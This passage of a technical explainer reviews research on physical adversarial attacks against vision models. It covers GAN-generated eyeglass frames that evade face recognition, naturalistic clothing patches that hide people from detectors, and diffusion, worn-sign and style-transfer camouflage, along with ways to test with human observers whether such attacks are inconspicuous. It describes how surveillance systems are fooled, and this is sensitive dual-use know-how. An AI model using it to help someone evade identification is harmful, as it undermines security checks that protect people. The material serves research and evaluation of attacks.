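The set also contains no information about who is wearing the glasses. The discriminator receives only the frames, so it gives a turquoise pair the same score whether the wearer is a student or a judge in court, and even if the pair is too wide for the wearer's face.

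The reference set reflects fashion only through search results, so a frame that millions of people own may appear just once, as may one that nobody bought. The researchers searched by colour and by brand, so their queries influenced how common each colour and brand is in the set. If they often searched for purple, purple frames will be more common in the set than on the street. The pictures also date from before 2018, and a set collected today would probably look different. A loud designer pair that few people would wear to an airport could fit this set perfectly and still attract a guard's attention.

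### Why a discriminator can replace a formula

A usable rule must score ordinary and odd frames differently, and an attack must be able to calculate how each pixel changes the score. A discriminator allows this calculation because it is a neural network. Training it on the reference set is supposed to make it score the two kinds of frames differently.

What it learns is a comparison of frequencies. Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

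D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is how common the image x is among the real examples and q(x) is how common it is among the generated ones. Suppose that amber tortoiseshell makes up 6% of the real frames and 2% of the generated ones. The ideal score is then 6 / 8 = 0.75, and training pushes the generator towards producing more of it. If smooth blends of green and magenta make up 0.1% of the real frames and 1.9% of the generated ones, they score 0.05. (Sharif and colleagues pretrained their discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real images, which lowers these ideal scores by a tenth.) Total variation ranked the two patterns the other way round. Nobody had to tell the discriminator that opticians sell tortoiseshell, because the examples contained it.

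The discriminator also keeps training during the attack. If the generator finds a pattern that scores well without looking real, that pattern appears among the generated images on the next even round, and the discriminator can learn to score it lower. A fixed measure such as LPIPS can't adjust in this way.

However, the score depends on how the real examples compare with whatever the generator is producing at that moment, so scores from two AGNs cannot be compared. A score of one half may mean that the frames are excellent or that the discriminator is poor. The discriminator's score is therefore weak evidence of realism.

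A discriminator is itself an image classifier, so adversarial examples can fool it too, and the generator trains with full access to its gradients, as in a white-box attack. Continued training reduces the risk that the generator exploits a quirk of the discriminator but cannot rule it out. The discriminator also takes images of only 64 by 176 pixels, so it cannot assess finer details that a person across a desk could see.

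### When fooling wins

Realism is one term in the sum that makes up the AGN objective, and the algorithm sets no minimum for the discriminator's score. It stops when the recogniser fails, so it can return a generator whose frames fool the recogniser but look unrealistic.

The training schedule suggests that this is a real problem. Sharif and colleagues pretrained the generator and discriminator on the eyeglasses alone for 200 epochs, until the generator produced realistic frames. They then limited the attack to at most one epoch, because longer runs produced conspicuous results, and used a quarter of the pretraining learning rate. If the attack used the same batches of 260 images, one epoch contained about 64 rounds, and only about 32 of them updated the generator.

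So the frames probably look ordinary mainly because the generator was pretrained. The attack adjusts an already good generator slightly towards fooling the recogniser, and the discriminator slows the loss of realism without preventing it. Longer training still spoiled the frames. This suggests that either a quarter of the weight was too little for the discriminator, or it was an imperfect substitute for human judgement and its scores stayed high while the frames got worse. The paper doesn't give those scores, so it is hard to tell which. A higher κ would help only in the first case.

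Sharif and colleagues wanted a few pairs of glasses that would let many different people dodge recognition, so they trained a generator on photographs of many subjects at once. When the number of subjects was large, the generator began to produce conspicuous patterns that did not resemble real eyeglasses. They then sorted the subjects into clusters of ten with similar faces and trained a separate generator for each cluster. After training on 100 people, ten pairs of glasses were enough for 92% of the remaining people to dodge one large recogniser and 94% to dodge the other. Members of the research team also judged the frames less conspicuous than before.

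The generator can also violate requirements that every training example meets. The training images contained only printable colours, yet some impersonation attempts failed because the fooling term had driven many pixels in the generated frames close to pure black or pure white, which the printer could not reproduce. The same can happen with properties that are much harder to define than colour range, such as ordinariness, or that nobody knows how to check.

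### Success rates against the 2016 attack

Requiring realism reduced the attack's success only slightly on digital images. Every dodging attempt succeeded against all four recognisers. Impersonation always succeeded against the two recognisers for ten people, and in 88% of attempts against the larger VGG and 90% against the larger OpenFace. With no constraint on appearance, the 2016 method had reached 98% and 88% on the same two systems.

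Three of the researchers did the physical trials, wearing the eyeglass frames and moving their heads in front of a camera, in conditions much like those of the 2016 trials. Each attempted dodging and impersonation against all four recognisers, with about 75 video frames per attempt. In dodging, the recognisers failed to name the wearer in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 attack. In impersonation, they named the target in 70%, compared with 31% for the 2016 attack. Both differences were statistically significant.

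The averages conceal a large difference between wearers, which appears when the published results are grouped by person:

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 attack | Dodging, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 attack | Impersonation, AGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his mid-20s | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Man in his early 40s | 96% | 96% | 50% | 71% |
| Woman in her mid-20s | 95% | 99% | 43% | 70% |

Almost all of the advantage in dodging comes from one man, for whom the older attack hardly worked. The two methods worked about equally well for the other two wearers. The advantage in impersonation is more convincing because all three wearers benefited.

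The impersonation figures also somewhat overstate the attack's success. When an attempt failed, the researchers picked another target at random and tried again, using 22 targets to get 12 results. The 70% average covers only the final target for each result. The published figures for the 2016 attack are for those same final targets, on which the AGN had already worked, so the comparison probably favours the AGN. The researchers also counted weak results as successes, including an impersonation of the actor Daniel Radcliffe that worked in only 3% of the video frames. If an operator had discarded answers below each recogniser's confidence threshold, the average would have fallen to about 39%.

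The attack also depended on knowing the recogniser. None of the video frames that dodged an OpenFace system dodged the VGG system for the same group of people, and only 7% to 18% of the frames that dodged a VGG system dodged the corresponding OpenFace system.

These results come from small tests on systems that are now old, so they are weak evidence about the risk from eyeglasses today. They do show that a generator trained to imitate the look of real frames could still fool the recognisers of the time.

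### Selecting from what the generator produces

A trained AGN can produce any number of frames, and an attacker needs only one pair. For the physical trials, Sharif and colleagues generated 48 pairs from each AGN, kept the 12 that fooled the recogniser best, then picked pairs by hand until one worked. An attacker can therefore meet part of the requirement after training, by discarding frames that look wrong.

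The researchers also did this on a larger scale with handwritten digits, using a classifier that was 99.48% accurate on images of 28 by 28 pixels. They pretrained ten GANs, one for each digit, and turned them into AGNs. The requirement here was that a generated 3, for example, should still be readable as a 3 even though the classifier misclassifies it. As with the eyeglasses, nobody has a formula for what makes a 3 readable.

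The ten generators produced 600,000 images, 60,000 each. The classifier got 8.34% of them wrong, which is 50,040 images. The researchers ranked these by the product of the discriminator's score and the probability that the classifier gave to the correct digit, and kept the top tenth. That left 5,004 images, about one in every 120 of those generated.

The second factor can be fairly high even though the classifier misread all of these images, because it can misread a 3 while still giving "3" a fairly high probability. An image with a discriminator score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.45 for the correct digit gets 0.27. An image with a discriminator score of 0.9 but a probability of only 0.02 gets 0.018 and would probably be discarded. The ranking thus favours images that only just fooled the classifier, presumably because a higher probability for the correct digit suggests that the digit is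 still legible. Both numbers come from neural networks, and the paper reports no test of whether people could read the digits.

The selected images remained varied. The average distance between two attack images of the same digit was 8.34, compared with 9.25 in the original collection.

How a paper selected its examples matters when judging its claim that an attack is inconspicuous. A generator's average eyeglass frames may look much worse than the pair an attacker would choose, so a study of random outputs can understate the danger. Handpicked pictures can overstate it, because they don't show how many attempts were made. In the digit experiment, a reader who saw only the final 5,004 examples would not guess that more than 99% of the output had been discarded.

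### Attacks on face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since moved beyond eyeglasses. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, lists adversarial makeup, cloth masks, medical bandages, hat stickers and patterns of projected light. Physical attacks have also succeeded against products as well as research models. The survey describes textured three-dimensional pieces worn on the face that got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

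Physical attacks remain harder than digital ones. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) says that image-recognition networks are still highly vulnerable, but that attacks relying on precise control of the pixels are notoriously difficult to carry over to physical objects. The usual solution is to train on many simulated changes of size, angle and lighting, so that the pattern works under all of them.

An attack can also work without a generative network or access to the recogniser's weights. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a grey forehead patch by adding random blurred spots and keeping whichever most reduced the similarity between two photographs of the same person. They needed only the similarity scores from some 10,000 to 20,000 queries to one recogniser, ArcFace. Ten people then wore the patch on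 video. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the comparison photographs. FaceNet, a second recogniser that was not used to make the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The researchers did not test commercial systems.

Kaznacheev and colleagues required their patch to be grey and symmetrical, partly so that it would look more natural. On digital images, dropping the symmetry lowered success against ArcFace from 81% to 65%, and allowing colour lowered it to 70%. These rules about appearance helped the attack, probably because they left fewer patterns to search through. But a grey rectangle on the forehead is hard to overlook. The researchers say the method "preserves wearable aesthetics", but they measured only its effect on the recognisers.

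Wei and colleagues find the same gap across the field. They write that rules based on the size of the altered area or on total variation do not measure how socially awkward it would be to wear such an object, and that even makeup, masks and bandages designed to be inconspicuous "rely largely on qualitative argument rather than measurement".

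## Choosing how a generative model enforces realism

Long training made the AGN's eyeglasses less realistic because the updates that fooled the recogniser changed the same weights that made the frames look real. Later attacks keep a generator's output realistic in other ways. Most of them target object detectors or traffic-sign classifiers, but they face the same conflict between fooling a model and looking real, and their methods could in principle produce eyeglasses too.

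### Adjusting a pretrained generator

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues applied the AGN's basic design to a pretrained GAN that could generate images of a requested class, such as handwritten 3s. The requested class is the correct label, so the algorithm can check whether the classifier got the image wrong.

They also measured how much the two aims conflict by comparing, at each training step, the direction that would make the images more realistic with the direction that would fool the classifier. The score ranged from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite), and two random directions would rarely score above 0.001 or below −0.001. When training started from random weights, the score drifted towards −1, so almost every gain in fooling the classifier made the images less realistic. Starting from a pretrained GAN made the conflict much milder,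 which helps explain why Sharif and colleagues also needed pretraining.

Dunn and colleagues then changed how the two losses combine. Instead of adding them, they multiplied them:

Loss = s(L_real) · s(L_fool), where s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise

L_real is the ordinary GAN loss. In an untargeted attack, L_fool is the classifier's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the classifier errs. Suppose L_real is 1. If the classifier favours the correct class by 3 points, the update multiplies the realism gradient by 5 and the fooling gradient by 3. If it favours a wrong class by 5 points, the multipliers are about 1.01 and 0.02. The fooling gradient therefore has almost no effect on images that already fool the classifier, whereas a plain sum of the two losses would keep increasing the margin by which a digit 3 is misclassified.

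Nearly 100% of the images soon fooled the classifier, but they were noticeably unrealistic, so the researchers added an *attack rate*, μ. At each step, the algorithm uses the combined loss with probability μ and otherwise trains for realism alone. With μ at 0.1, about nine steps in ten are ordinary GAN training.

Dunn and colleagues used that setting on BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Targeted attacks typically took about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen wrong label, and only about ten of those steps would have included the fooling term at that setting. Even so, the Inception Score, an automatic measure that is high when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied, typically fell from 70 to 12. Some of the drop may reflect confusion in that classifier rather than worse-looking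 images, but the drop is large. They speculated that much longer training would let the discriminator restore the lost realism, but the AGN's decline with longer training suggests otherwise.

A generator whose weights change can also stop producing images of the class the attacker requested. If an image meant to be a 3 starts to look like an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is correct, and the attack has failed even though the algorithm counts it as a success.

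Dunn and colleagues contrast their approach with one by Wang and colleagues, which penalises the generator when its output differs from the image it would have produced from the same random input before the attack. This should limit the drift, but the penalty is an Lp-norm, which is a flawed measure of how similar images look. The penalty also restricts the search to images near existing ones.

Changing the GAN's weights has an advantage against a defender who adapts. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained a classifier, adding 80,000 attack images each time, and then restarted the attack from the original GAN. In the early rounds, the attack recovered until more than 80% of its images fooled the classifier, and it could still find new errors after 30 rounds. Similar retraining quickly stopped an older attack that searched a GAN without changing its weights.

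### Freezing the generator and searching its codes

That older idea has become popular anyway, because a generator whose weights never change cannot forget how to draw. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used it to make pictures for T-shirts that hide the wearer from an object detector. A detector draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a probability of containing any object and a probability for each class, such as "person". The attack works as follows:

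1. It draws a code z, a list of 120 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and has BigGAN turn it into a picture of a dog.
2. It places the picture on the clothes of people in training photographs and runs the detector.
3. In each photograph, it finds the box with the highest product of the two probabilities. A box with 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "person" scores 0.72.
4. It calculates how each of the 120 numbers affects the average of these scores and adjusts z to lower it, with a small penalty on total variation.
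5. It resets any number above τ to τ and any number below −τ to −τ.

The fooling signal can only steer the search among images that the generator can already produce. Most images from typical codes are realistic, because the generator was trained to turn such codes into images that pass the discriminator. This training did not make images from very unusual codes look real, so a search that moves far enough from typical codes will find images that resemble no photograph. The limit τ is meant to keep the search from going that far.

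Hu and colleagues set τ to 50 by default, which is very loose. Fewer than one in a hundred typical codes contain any number beyond 4 in either direction. A typical code has a length of about √120, or 11, while one with every number at the limit would have a length of about 548. At this setting, the realism therefore probably comes more from the frozen weights and the typical starting point than from the limit. A much tighter limit would keep the codes typical but leave fewer pictures to choose from.

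Fewer pictures usually mean a weaker attack. Hu and colleagues give another reason why realism weakens an attack. Detectors train on huge numbers of photographs and learn to ignore the variation in them, so the more a patch resembles an ordinary photograph, the less likely it is to contain anything that confuses the detector. When they made five patches with different code sizes, the larger codes gave stronger attacks.

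In their other results, the dog picture kept most of the attack's strength. They measured mean average precision, which was 100 when nobody wore a patch and falls as the detector misses more people. Against the YOLOv2 detector, a plain grey patch lowered it to 72.66, the dog picture to 12.06, and an older patch with no realistic appearance to 2.13.

The choice of picture also mattered. Against YOLOv4tiny, a smaller detector, the dog scored 8.67 and a peacock 25.16, where a lower score means a stronger attack. Three anime faces from a different generator, StyleGAN2, scored between 34 and 40. An attacker who needs a particular look may therefore lose far more attack strength than one who accepts whichever picture works best.

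A code of 120 numbers also limits how many extra requirements a patch can meet. The researchers tried to make the patch withstand rotation, movement, creases, blur and partial covering together. Under those conditions, a patch trained with all of them scored 60.44, only slightly better than the 63.37 for a patch trained with none. They suspected that the generator could not produce an image that met every requirement. Training with blur or partial covering often produced unrealistic patches.

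Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, compared a frozen generator with joint training, in which the GAN learns to generate images during the attack. Their patches had to hide objects near the patch as well as those underneath it. For joint training, they used a small GAN, DCGAN, and 1,385 pictures of flowers. The simplest version produced badly distorted patches that had no effect on nearby objects. Updating the generator a second time in each round, using the detector's error, kept the patches looking like flowers, although the flower changed from a dandelion to a daisy during training.

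The frozen generators had a different problem. DCGAN's flowers grew darker the longer the search ran, and a daisy from BigGAN turned completely black, although the detector still missed a person beside it. Evidently, a frozen generator can produce unrealistic pictures when the search gives it unusual codes. Randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast during the search, and adding a little noise, fixed this for BigGAN, and the black background became something like a field.

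The researchers also made patches meant to work in any image and tested them on 45 photographs. The average precision for people was 80.3 with no patch and 55.2 with a plain black square. It was 46.0 with the jointly trained patch, between 32.0 and 41.8 with the patches from frozen generators, and 28.4 with a patch whose appearance was unconstrained. So freezing the generator did not weaken the attack compared with joint training. The mean over all classes is much less informative, because the black square alone lowered it from 43.8 to 4.2, and every other patch scored between 3.4 and 4.4.

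These experiments also show the main limitation of a general-purpose image generator, which is that its training covers what objects look like but not where people expect to see them. BigGAN can draw a convincing daisy, but here the daisy hovered over a cyclist in a street. Clothing is an easy case because a picture of a dog or a flower is unremarkable on a T-shirt. For eyeglasses, the attacker would need a generator trained on eyeglasses or one that can draw patterns suitable for the frames.

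### Searching with only the detector's answers

Hu and colleagues needed white-box access to calculate how each number in the code affects the detector. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, replaced this calculation with trial and error. Their attack adds random noise to the current code many times, draws a patch from each altered code, and records how well each patch hides people. It then estimates the slope of the loss as

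(1 / nσ) · Σ Lᵢεᵢ

where n is the number of altered codes, σ the size of the noise, εᵢ the random direction of the i-th alteration and Lᵢ the resulting loss. Take a single number from the code, with σ = 0.1 and two alterations, one up (ε = 1) and one down (ε = −1). If the losses are 0.60 and 0.64, the estimate is (0.60 − 0.64) / 0.2 = −0.2. Raising the number lowers the loss, so the attack raises it. With 110 altered codes in each of 1,000 rounds, the full search used 110,000 queries.

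Lapid and colleagues also limited the codes, choosing τ = 10 by looking at the patches. They found that the patches often became highly abstract, so they added a separate classifier, ResNet-50, to raise the loss when a patch no longer resembles the requested class. This partly substitutes for the discriminator, which is not used once the generator is frozen. But a crude or distorted dog may still pass, because the classifier tests whether the picture is recognisable as a dog.

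When the best results at each setting are compared, doubling the safeguard's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 weakened the attack against all five detectors, by 2.3 to 5.7 points of average precision. However, the paper's discussion of its settings describes a higher weight as improving the attack.

For an attacker without white-box access, though, the generator can make the attack stronger. It reduces the search from the 49,152 colour values in a BigGAN patch to the 120 numbers in the code. Against Tiny-YOLOv3, searching over the code lowered average precision from 100 to 23.2, while a similar search over pixels, with the same number of queries, lowered it only to 77.7. Rules about appearance also helped Kaznacheev and colleagues' query-based search. With white-box access, adjusting pixels directly was more effective, lowering average precision to 8.4, compared with 16.9 for Hu and colleagues' generator-based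 method. The effect of realism on an attack's strength therefore depends on the attacker's access.

### Diffusion models

GANs have another weakness, *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image even when the training set contains many. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) presents a method for making clothing patches with a diffusion model instead, also pretrained on natural images. According to the paper, the model produces better and more varied pictures than a GAN, and the method balances variety and naturalness better than that of Hu and colleagues.

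A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. During training, an algorithm adds noise to real images and a network learns to predict the noise. If x₀ is a pixel's original value, ε is the noise and ā is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the image gets noisier, the noisy value is

x = √ā · x₀ + √(1 − ā) · ε

With ā = 0.64, an original value of 0.5 and noise of −1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. A network that predicts noise of −0.9 would estimate the original as (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, which is close to the true 0.5. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise and predicts the remaining noise again, often for dozens of steps. The realism comes from this repeated correction towards the training images.

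*Guidance* steers the steps towards something the user wants. In a common version, the network predicts the noise with and without a text description, and the sampler multiplies the difference by a guidance weight and adds the result to the prediction made without the description. If the predictions for one pixel are 0.3 with the description and 0.2 without, a weight of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A higher weight usually makes the image match the description more closely but reduces variety, and a very high one can produce harsh, oversaturated colours.

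An attacker can steer generation toward fooling the target model in several ways. She can search for starting noise that leads to a successful patch, which is equivalent to searching a GAN's codes. She can also add a second kind of guidance that moves the image slightly toward fooling the target model at each step. Or she can retrain the network's weights, which carries the same risk to realism as in the AGN.

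With guidance, the weight of the fooling signal controls how strongly it alters the image, but its timing also matters. Early denoising steps mostly settle the image's layout, and late steps its fine detail. Later steps can undo an early change, while a change made in the last steps is more likely to survive, possibly as a visible pattern that the network can no longer correct.

Denoising removes some adversarial patterns. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a defence for traffic-sign classifiers. Passing altered signs through a diffusion model before classifying them made the classifiers considerably more accurate. An attacker who generates images with such a model has to overcome the same denoising, which may erase a weak fooling signal, but strengthening the signal may leave artefacts.

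Diffusion models are also slower than GANs. Lapid and colleagues preferred GANs because they generate images quickly and from short codes. If a diffusion model needed 50 steps per image, the 110,000 patches in their search would require 5.5 million passes through the network. A diffusion model's starting noise usually contains thousands of numbers, which makes a search by trial and error harder.

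An attacker can specify the object with a text description, such as "tortoiseshell eyeglass frames", and so may not need to collect a reference set. What such frames look like then depends on the model's training images, which the attacker doesn't choose. Even with a good description, the object can look out of place, like the daisy in the street, unless the attacker also chooses one that belongs in the scene.

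### Learned wear and damage

Irshad and colleagues avoided that problem by altering an object already in place. Their attack, AdvWT, makes a traffic sign look worn, with rust, dirt, cracks, fading or peeling paint. Drivers expect such damage on outdoor signs, so, unlike a daisy, the altered sign fits its surroundings.

The reference set consists of 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. A GAN called StarGAN-v2 learns to translate between the two groups without needing pictures of the same sign before and after damage. It summarises the look of the damage in a list of numbers, the *style code*, and its generator applies that code to a clean sign. One training loss penalises the generator when translating a damaged sign back doesn't restore the original, which discourages it from turning a 50 into an 80. Another loss rewards it for producing different damage from different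 codes.

The search then starts from a randomly drawn damage code. In each of up to 15 rounds, it tries 30 codes near the current one and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. It stops at the first misclassification. Each number in the code can move by up to α times its size, and α rises from 0.1 to 1.5 during the search. A number of 0.5 can move to between 0.45 and 0.55 at first and, if it is still 0.5, to between −0.25 and 1.25 at the end. The attack needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

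The attack succeeded in 84% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the classifier and the set of signs. As α increased, the attack succeeded more often, but the signs looked less like the clean originals as measured by SSIM, which Irshad and colleagues used as a stand-in for realism. They chose the highest α so that about 98% of attacks would succeed.

Both choices are questionable. Like LPIPS for eyeglasses, SSIM compares the altered object with its original, so a sign with real rust would also score badly. Choosing the limit for its success rate does not protect realism, because the limit is then as loose as the attack requires. At high settings, the damage may look real but still make the sign hard for people to read, or look odd on an otherwise new road.

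Irshad and colleagues say that AdvWT's alterations, unlike those of other attacks, emerge gradually over time. Ordinary wear does develop gradually, but the particular pattern found by the search would almost never appear by itself, so somebody has to put it on the sign. In the physical tests, it was printed as part of the sign. From close up, people may notice that the peeling paint is only a flat print.

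### Copying the style of one image

All these methods learn what is ordinary from many pictures. AdvCam, the attack in the 2020 paper that is also called *Adversarial Camouflage*, needs only one, which the attacker chooses. To make a stop sign look stained, she supplies a picture of a stain, marks the part of the sign to alter, and lets the attack copy the stain's colours and textures there. It minimises

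(L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + λ · L_fool

The style term matters most. AdvCam passes both images through a neural network and, for each image, makes a table called a *Gram matrix* that records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. Suppose one feature responds to brown and another to roughness, and the stain has the values (1, 0, 1) for both at three positions. Their entry is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the rough brown spots move to the second and third positions, the entry is still 2. If the first and third positions are brown but only the second is rough, the entry is 0. The style loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The content term keeps the original object recognisable, and the smoothness term is much like the total variation penalty in the 2016 attack.

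The weight λ controls the balance between realism and attack success. The researchers started λ at 1,000 and raised it in steps of 1,000, to at most 10,000, until the attack succeeded, so they used roughly the smallest weight that worked. In a test with a fixed region, a higher λ improved success by up to 20%. Enlarging the region at a fixed λ improved it by up to 40%, but also made more of the alteration visible.

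AdvCam's main advantage is that a person decides what would look normal in a given place. The researchers made a classifier mistake a revolver for toilet tissue by altering a price tag, and a minivan for a traffic light by altering posters on the wall behind the minivan. A generator trained on thousands of dog images can't learn from them that a price tag is a good place to hide an alteration.

This makes realism depend on the attacker's taste and on a single picture. Because a Gram matrix does not record position, the result can have the right texture in a senseless arrangement, such as streaks of rust that do not run down from a bolt. Irshad and colleagues similarly criticise style-based attacks because applying one set of style statistics to a whole surface often introduces artificial textures and colours. They also left AdvCam out of their main comparison, partly because it has no clear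 rule for selecting the style image. A single reference picture also provides little variety, and repeating the same stain could attract attention.

### Comparing the controls

None of the controls measures realism directly. Researchers set them by looking at the results, by how often the attack succeeded, or with a proxy such as SSIM, so readers can infer little from a value of τ or λ about how the object would look to other people.

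| Attack | Source of realism | Control | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weights (Dunn and colleagues) | Pretraining and a discriminator that keeps learning | Attack rate μ | Artefacts, or an image that no longer shows the requested object |
| Code search with gradients (Hu and colleagues) | Frozen GAN | Code limit τ | Unrealistic images from unusual codes, or a realistic object in an absurd place |
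| Code search with queries (Lapid and colleagues) | Frozen GAN and a separate classifier | Code limit τ and the classifier's weight | Abstract patches |
| Diffusion (*Diffusion to Confusion* and similar methods) | Repeated denoising | With guidance, the weight and timing of the fooling signal | Artefacts, or a fooling signal that denoising removes |
| AdvWT (Irshad and colleagues) | Pictures of damaged signs | Range α around the damage code | Damage too heavy for the sign or its surroundings |
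| AdvCam (*Adversarial Camouflage*) | One style image and the attacker's judgement | Fooling weight λ | Right texture in a senseless arrangement, with little variety |

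## Designing a test with human observers

Many researchers call an attack natural without testing the claim on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty of them included a claim that the attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 had no experiment to support it. Only five reported tests on people, and their methods differed widely.

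Most tests with human observers are *rating tasks*, in which participants know that they are judging how real or natural something looks. In a *noticing task*, nobody tells participants that there is anything to look for. A rating task is cheaper and easier to run, but its result depends heavily on its setup.

### The question

Sharif and colleagues asked whether a pair of eyeglasses was real or algorithmically generated. This question has a correct answer, so it tests whether people can tell the two apart. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) preferred this type of question for the same reason in an experiment with about 50,000 visitors to a website. They argue that questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?" collect only opinions, and that participants may give the answer they think the researchers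 want.

A guard may correctly guess that the design of a traveller's frames was "generated by an algorithm" without finding the frames suspicious. The label "real" is vague, because for a flat picture of frames it could mean that the design is on sale or that the picture looks like a photograph.

Asking whether the frames look suspicious is closer to the 2017 definition of inconspicuous, but it puts the idea of suspicion into people's heads. Researchers also can't rely on asking people whether they would have noticed them. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that most people overestimate their ability to spot such images because they remember their correct guesses and often never find out that an image fooled them.

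A rating scale allows for degrees. Lapid and colleagues had 40 people rate patches from 1 to 7 for naturalness, which they defined as how authentic an image appears, with realistic scenes and "genuine lighting and structure". By that definition, a realistic picture of a dog is natural wherever it appears, so the ratings don't measure whether a patch looks out of place. Averages also hide disagreement. A pair of glasses that ten people all rate 3 out of 5 has the same average as a pair that five people rate 1 and five rate 5, but the second pair is much riskier to wear past a guard.

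People also differ in how they use a scale. In *RAISE* (2025), a study of how realistic images look, participants rated images from 0 to 100 on a scale with five labels, from "Bad" to "Excellent". They first practised on five images chosen to cover the whole range, which gave everyone similar reference points.

Researchers can also show observers a real item and a generated one together and ask which is which. Someone who tends to call everything fake still has to choose, so that tendency matters less. However, a guard never sees the attacker's frames next to a genuine pair. The wording of the question can also affect the result. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people two written answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by the AI model GPT-5. Participants' sensitivity, a measure that is zero when people cannot tell the items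 apart, was 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and only 0.27 when they looked for the human's, even though finding either answer identifies the other. If the same holds for eyeglasses, researchers could make an attack seem more realistic by asking which pair is real rather than which is fake.

### The comparison items

The *marked-real rate* is the share of judgements in which people call an item real. A rate of 45% for adversarial frames could mean that the frames are poor imitations, or that the pictures make all frames look fake. To find out which, researchers need the rate for ordinary frames in the same study.

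Each kind of item in the test needs its own real examples, because people may distrust some kinds even when they are real. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judged images that might serve as legal evidence. They accepted 48.7% of real receipts as real, compared with 68.8% of real pictures of damaged electronics, so they distrusted receipts in general. They also accepted fewer of the synthetic receipts (29.1%) than of the synthetic pictures of damage (43.1%), but given that general distrust, this difference alone doesn't show that the receipts were worse fakes.

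The ordinary items must also go through the same processing as the attacks. In the eyeglass study, the "real" frames came from the AGN's pretraining set, so they differed from the attack frames only in colouring. If Sharif and colleagues had used shop photographs, participants could have picked out the real glasses by their hinges and shadows. But the processed frames no longer looked much like actual glasses, so participants could reasonably doubt them too. The researchers therefore counted attack frames as inconspicuous if participants marked them as real about as often as the ordinary frames, even if both rates were low.

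Another drawback of using the pretraining images is that a generator could do well in the test just by copying some of them. Real frames left out of the generator's training would make a fairer comparison.

In their study of attacks painted on cars, Li and colleagues included both plain cars and cars with harmless painted patterns. The cars with harmless patterns are the better comparison, because people may find any bold pattern on a car odd, whether or not it fools a classifier. For eyeglasses, the equivalent is ordinary patterned frames. Researchers could also include frames made by the generator before it was trained to fool the recogniser. If people already doubted those frames, the attack would not be the only cause of their suspicion.

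An older attack is too easy a baseline on its own. If people mark 20% of the old attack's frames, 35% of the new attack's and 80% of ordinary frames as real, the new attack is an improvement, but its frames are still poor imitations. Lapid and colleagues compared three of their own patches with three from each of two earlier attacks. They say the survey also compared the patches with authentic images, but they give scores only for the attacks. They also rescaled the average ratings to run from 0 to 100, and one patch scored 0 and another 100. These were probably just the patches rated least and most natural of the nine, so a score of 100 does not mean people mistook the patch for a photograph.

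Selecting attack items before the test imitates what an attacker would do, but removing them after seeing the answers is hard to defend. Kamali and colleagues selected their 450 generated images from more than 3,000, and later tested 482 images that nobody had selected. For most of their analyses, they excluded images that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time, because they wanted to study ambiguous cases. This rule removed 68 generated images but only four real ones, and in a study of adversarial glasses it would discard the attack's worst failures.

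### Sensitivity and response bias

A marked-real rate depends on both how well people can tell items apart, which is their *sensitivity*, and how readily they call anything real, which is their *response bias*. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the observer some impression of realism, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for real frames and another for attack frames. In the simplest version, the two curves have the same width. The observer answers "real" whenever the impression is above her threshold.

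Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = Z(R) − Z(A)

R is the share of real frames that people mark as real, and A is the share of attack frames they mark as real. Z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. When d′ is zero, people mark both kinds of frames as real equally often.

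Many researchers define d′ as Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where a hit is a generated item that people call generated and a false alarm is a real item that they call generated. This gives the same number. The usual measure of bias, written in terms of R and A, is

c = ½ · [Z(R) + Z(A)]

It is positive when people lean towards "real" and negative when they lean towards "generated".

Suppose two groups of people each judge 20 real and 20 attack frames. The numbers are invented:

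| Group | Real frames marked real | Attack frames marked real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Online workers | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.13 | −0.19 |

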